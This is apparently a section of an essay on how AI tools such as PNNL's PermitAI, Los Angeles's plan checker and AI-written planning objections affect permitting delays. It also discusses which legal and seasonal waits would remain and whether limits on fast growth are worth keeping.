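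Governments have overridden legal limits most drastically because of military rivalry. In 1943 the American government took over a large area around Hanford, Washington, to make plutonium for atomic bombs. It ordered about 1,500 people to leave, many with about 30 days' notice. The first large reactor started up in September 1944, about a year after construction began. The government is still cleaning up the radioactive waste more than 80 years later.

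Rivalry has had much less effect on local decisions. Towns paused data centres in 2026 even though American politicians often describe AI as a race with China. A mayor who refuses a data centre is not held responsible for the national consequences. Military pressure would probably matter most where a national government could make the decision itself, as the US government did at Hanford.

### Tools that help officials

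AI may shorten the process even if the rules stay the same. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), an American government laboratory, is developing a set of tools for federal environmental reviews. PNNL's *PermitAI* reports large savings on some tasks:

- Sorting and summarising public comments took 94% less time on average, across more than ten real cases at four agencies.
- Searching past reviews took about half as long.
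- Drafting sections of an environmental impact statement could take up to about 15% less time.

The drafting figure comes from a test that PNNL ran with OpenAI. According to PNNL's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026), 19 experts set 102 writing tasks based on published impact statements. AI coding agents searched the source documents, wrote a section and revised it. The experts estimated that this could save one to five hours per subsection, but the drafts still needed human oversight.

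If an impact statement had 100 subsections and AI saved five hours on each, it would save 500 hours in total, or 50 hours for each of ten specialists. That is little more than a working week in a process that typically takes over two years. Newer AI systems will probably save much more time on drafting, but much of the delay comes from other steps.

Los Angeles uses AI to check building plans. After fires destroyed nearly 13,000 homes in and around the city in January 2025, California gave local officials an AI plan checker for free. Governor Gavin Newsom complained that the pace of local permits was "not meeting the magnitude of the challenge" (Cal OES, *Governor Newsom announces launch of new AI tool*). In July 2025, the county opened its pilot to owners of single-family homes in two burnt areas (LA County, 2025).

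An owner uploads drawings, and the software compares them with the zoning and building rules. For a house that replaces a similar one, for example, it checks whether the new building is more than 10% taller than the old one. It also checks room sizes, windows and smoke alarms. The software cannot yet check structural calculations, energy documents, or electrical and plumbing plans, according to LA County's *Rebuilding Together* (2026). A human planner still reviews the result.

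When promoting its software to residents, Archistar claimed that it could cut a 12-month permit process to less than two months with one human check, or to nothing if a city let the software approve plans by itself. Archistar's *AI Plan Review Platform* quotes one customer who measured a 54% cut in processing time and another who saved roughly half the time on zoning checks, but it does not name the cities they work for. The county's presentation gives no figure for time saved.

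Faster permits have not yet produced many finished homes. Navarro reports in *The Permit Is Not the Porch* that officials had issued more than 2,600 permits in the burnt areas by January 2026, but owners had completed only 13 homes by early March. Navarro suggests that insurance disputes, high costs, scarce workers and missing utility connections are now delaying rebuilding. The comparison is a little unfair, because a house takes many months to build and many of the permits were recent. Still, cheap machine labour would help with several obstacles that faster plan checking would not.

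Los Angeles is also an easy case for AI because the rules for replacing a burnt house are specific, so software can check, for example, whether a wall is too close to the boundary. AI could make this kind of by-right approval almost instant. It could do much less to speed up discretionary approval, because software cannot settle whether a council should allow a factory that its voters dislike.

In England, AI could relieve a shortage of planning staff. MHCLG's *Local Authority Planning Capacity and Capability Survey 2025* (2025) found that councils still had difficulty recruiting planners. According to Guildford Society's *Planning --- The War of the AI Tools?*, a government tool called Extract digitises old planning records in about three minutes, compared with one to two hours by hand. Five councils have tested another tool, which summarises public responses to local plans. Early in the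 trial, a planning officer in Greenwich predicted that it would save weeks, according to MHCLG's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026).

### Tools that help objectors

Residents can also use AI to oppose projects. Marginal Revolution's *Solve for the NIMBY equilibrium?* (2025) quotes a Guardian report on Objector, a British service that scans a planning application for grounds to object and ranks each as high, medium or low impact. It writes letters to the council and speeches for council meetings, and makes videos to influence councillors. The service costs £45 for an ordinary application and £249 for a larger scheme, and neighbours can split the larger fee.

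Some people use an ordinary chatbot to write their objections. Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system* describes a resident in the Midlands who sent more than 500 objection emails about one housing application, all apparently written by AI. They included an error-filled 160-page report on the developer's 35-page transport statement. Another objector accidentally sent the council their whole conversation with ChatGPT. Once the letter covered their own concerns, the objector asked what else to add, and ChatGPT suggested flood risk, heritage and other problems they had not mentioned.

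Repeating an objection gives it no extra weight, because planners must judge each point on its merits. But they also have to read and record every response, even a worthless one. *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations*, from PAS, an advisory service for English councils, confirms that councils are receiving more AI-written responses. None of these sources measures how much longer decisions now take.

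The number of objections alone may be a temporary problem, since software could sort 500 emails in about 12 minutes at the speed PNNL reports for its comment tool. Better objections would be harder to deal with. If an AI system found a real mistake in a flood study, officials would have more work, and opponents might sue over it. Agencies could respond by making their reviews even longer, as some already do to protect themselves from lawsuits.

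That could still be good for the public. Developers have long paid consultants and lawyers that most neighbours cannot afford, and Objector's co-founder argues that the service makes the process fairer, according to The Negotiator's *‘Supercharged’ AI-created nimbyism to jam planning*. RTPI's *Are we consulting with people*, from the British planners' institute, also warns against treating AI-assisted objections simply as a nuisance.

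Governments could limit the extra work without banning AI. Longwall suggests word limits, firm deadlines and a rule that objectors declare their use of AI, which official guidance already asks them to do in planning appeals. Deadlines would not solve everything, because examinations of national infrastructure projects are already limited to six months, and the planning lawyer Robbie Owen warns in Pinsent Masons' *Planning system 'must keep pace' with increased AI use in objections* that AI-written submissions could overload them.

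### Which waits would remain

AI can speed up desk work, but it cannot shorten waits set by law, the seasons or other people's right to be heard.

| Wait | What AI could speed up | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Research and drafting | Most of the work | Checks by experts |
| Plan checks | Comparing drawings with written rules | Human approval, where the law requires it |
| Backlogs caused by staff shortages | Most of the queue | Difficult cases and new objections |
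| Public comment periods | Sorting the comments afterwards | The full legal period |
| Seasonal wildlife surveys | Identifying animals in recordings and photographs | The wait for the right season |
| Council votes | Preparing reports for councillors | Meeting dates and the risk of refusal |
| Trials | Legal research and drafting | Time for each side to respond, and the court's calendar |

A short seasonal survey can delay a project for months. Ecologists in England look for great crested newts in ponds during the spring breeding season, so a developer who finishes a design in July may have to wait about eight months for the next survey, however quickly AI can analyse the results.

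Suppose a review takes 26 months, close to the recent American median for an impact statement, with 14 months due to research, drafting and staff shortages, ten to surveys and two to public comment. If AI cut the 14 months to almost nothing, the review would still take a year. An economy growing at a continuous rate of 0.5 a year would grow by about 65% before approval, instead of nearly tripling. Builders could plan ahead much more easily, but a 15-month lawsuit would extend the wait from 12 months to 27.

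Legislatures could shorten many of the remaining waits by giving people less time, as Germany did when it allowed the public one week to inspect plans for its gas terminals. Even with AI, legislatures would have to make that political choice.

### The case for keeping the limits

Citizens may have good reasons to want slower building. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that regulation would stop explosive growth, but they write that restrictions on AI "may well be prudent" because such restrictions could put safety and social welfare ahead of growth.

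Mistakes would spread quickly in an economy that doubled every year. If it took three years to discover that a new industrial process poisoned groundwater, eight times as many plants could be using it by then. A review that delayed the first plants by a year might prevent much more damage than it would today. Some losses, such as a destroyed wetland, are also hard or impossible to reverse.

People living near the factories might put up with the noise and lose the land well before they saw much benefit, such as better homes or cheaper goods. This is because most output in the fastest-growing version of Binder's economy is machinery, materials, energy and more factories.

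Binder also worries that automation could weaken citizens' political power. Governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which gives citizens some influence over them. A government with automated factories and weapons would need its citizens much less, and could ignore them as some oil-rich states do now. It could also override local objections more easily. Planning votes and lawsuits are among the ways people can still slow such a change, which is a reason to be careful about removing them early.

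People could lose a lot by waiting. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or at least 3.3 doublings. At Binder's wartime growth rate, that would take about three years, or just over seven if new structures faced a five-year legal lag. Both figures are too short for a real economy because they assume that nobody consumes anything in the meantime, but the gap of about four years gives a rough idea of the delay. Some voters in rich countries might gladly accept it in return for more safety. Many of the people who would lose most from it are poor and live in other countries, so they have no vote on it.

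Local refusals are also weak evidence that citizens want slower growth overall. A resident may oppose a factory next door and still want the country to build many of them. People who attend planning meetings are often older and more opposed to building than their neighbours. Longwall proposes polling a representative group of residents instead of relying on those who choose to write in. A national poll that stated both the likely gains and the likely harms would measure what citizens want better than a count of objections does.
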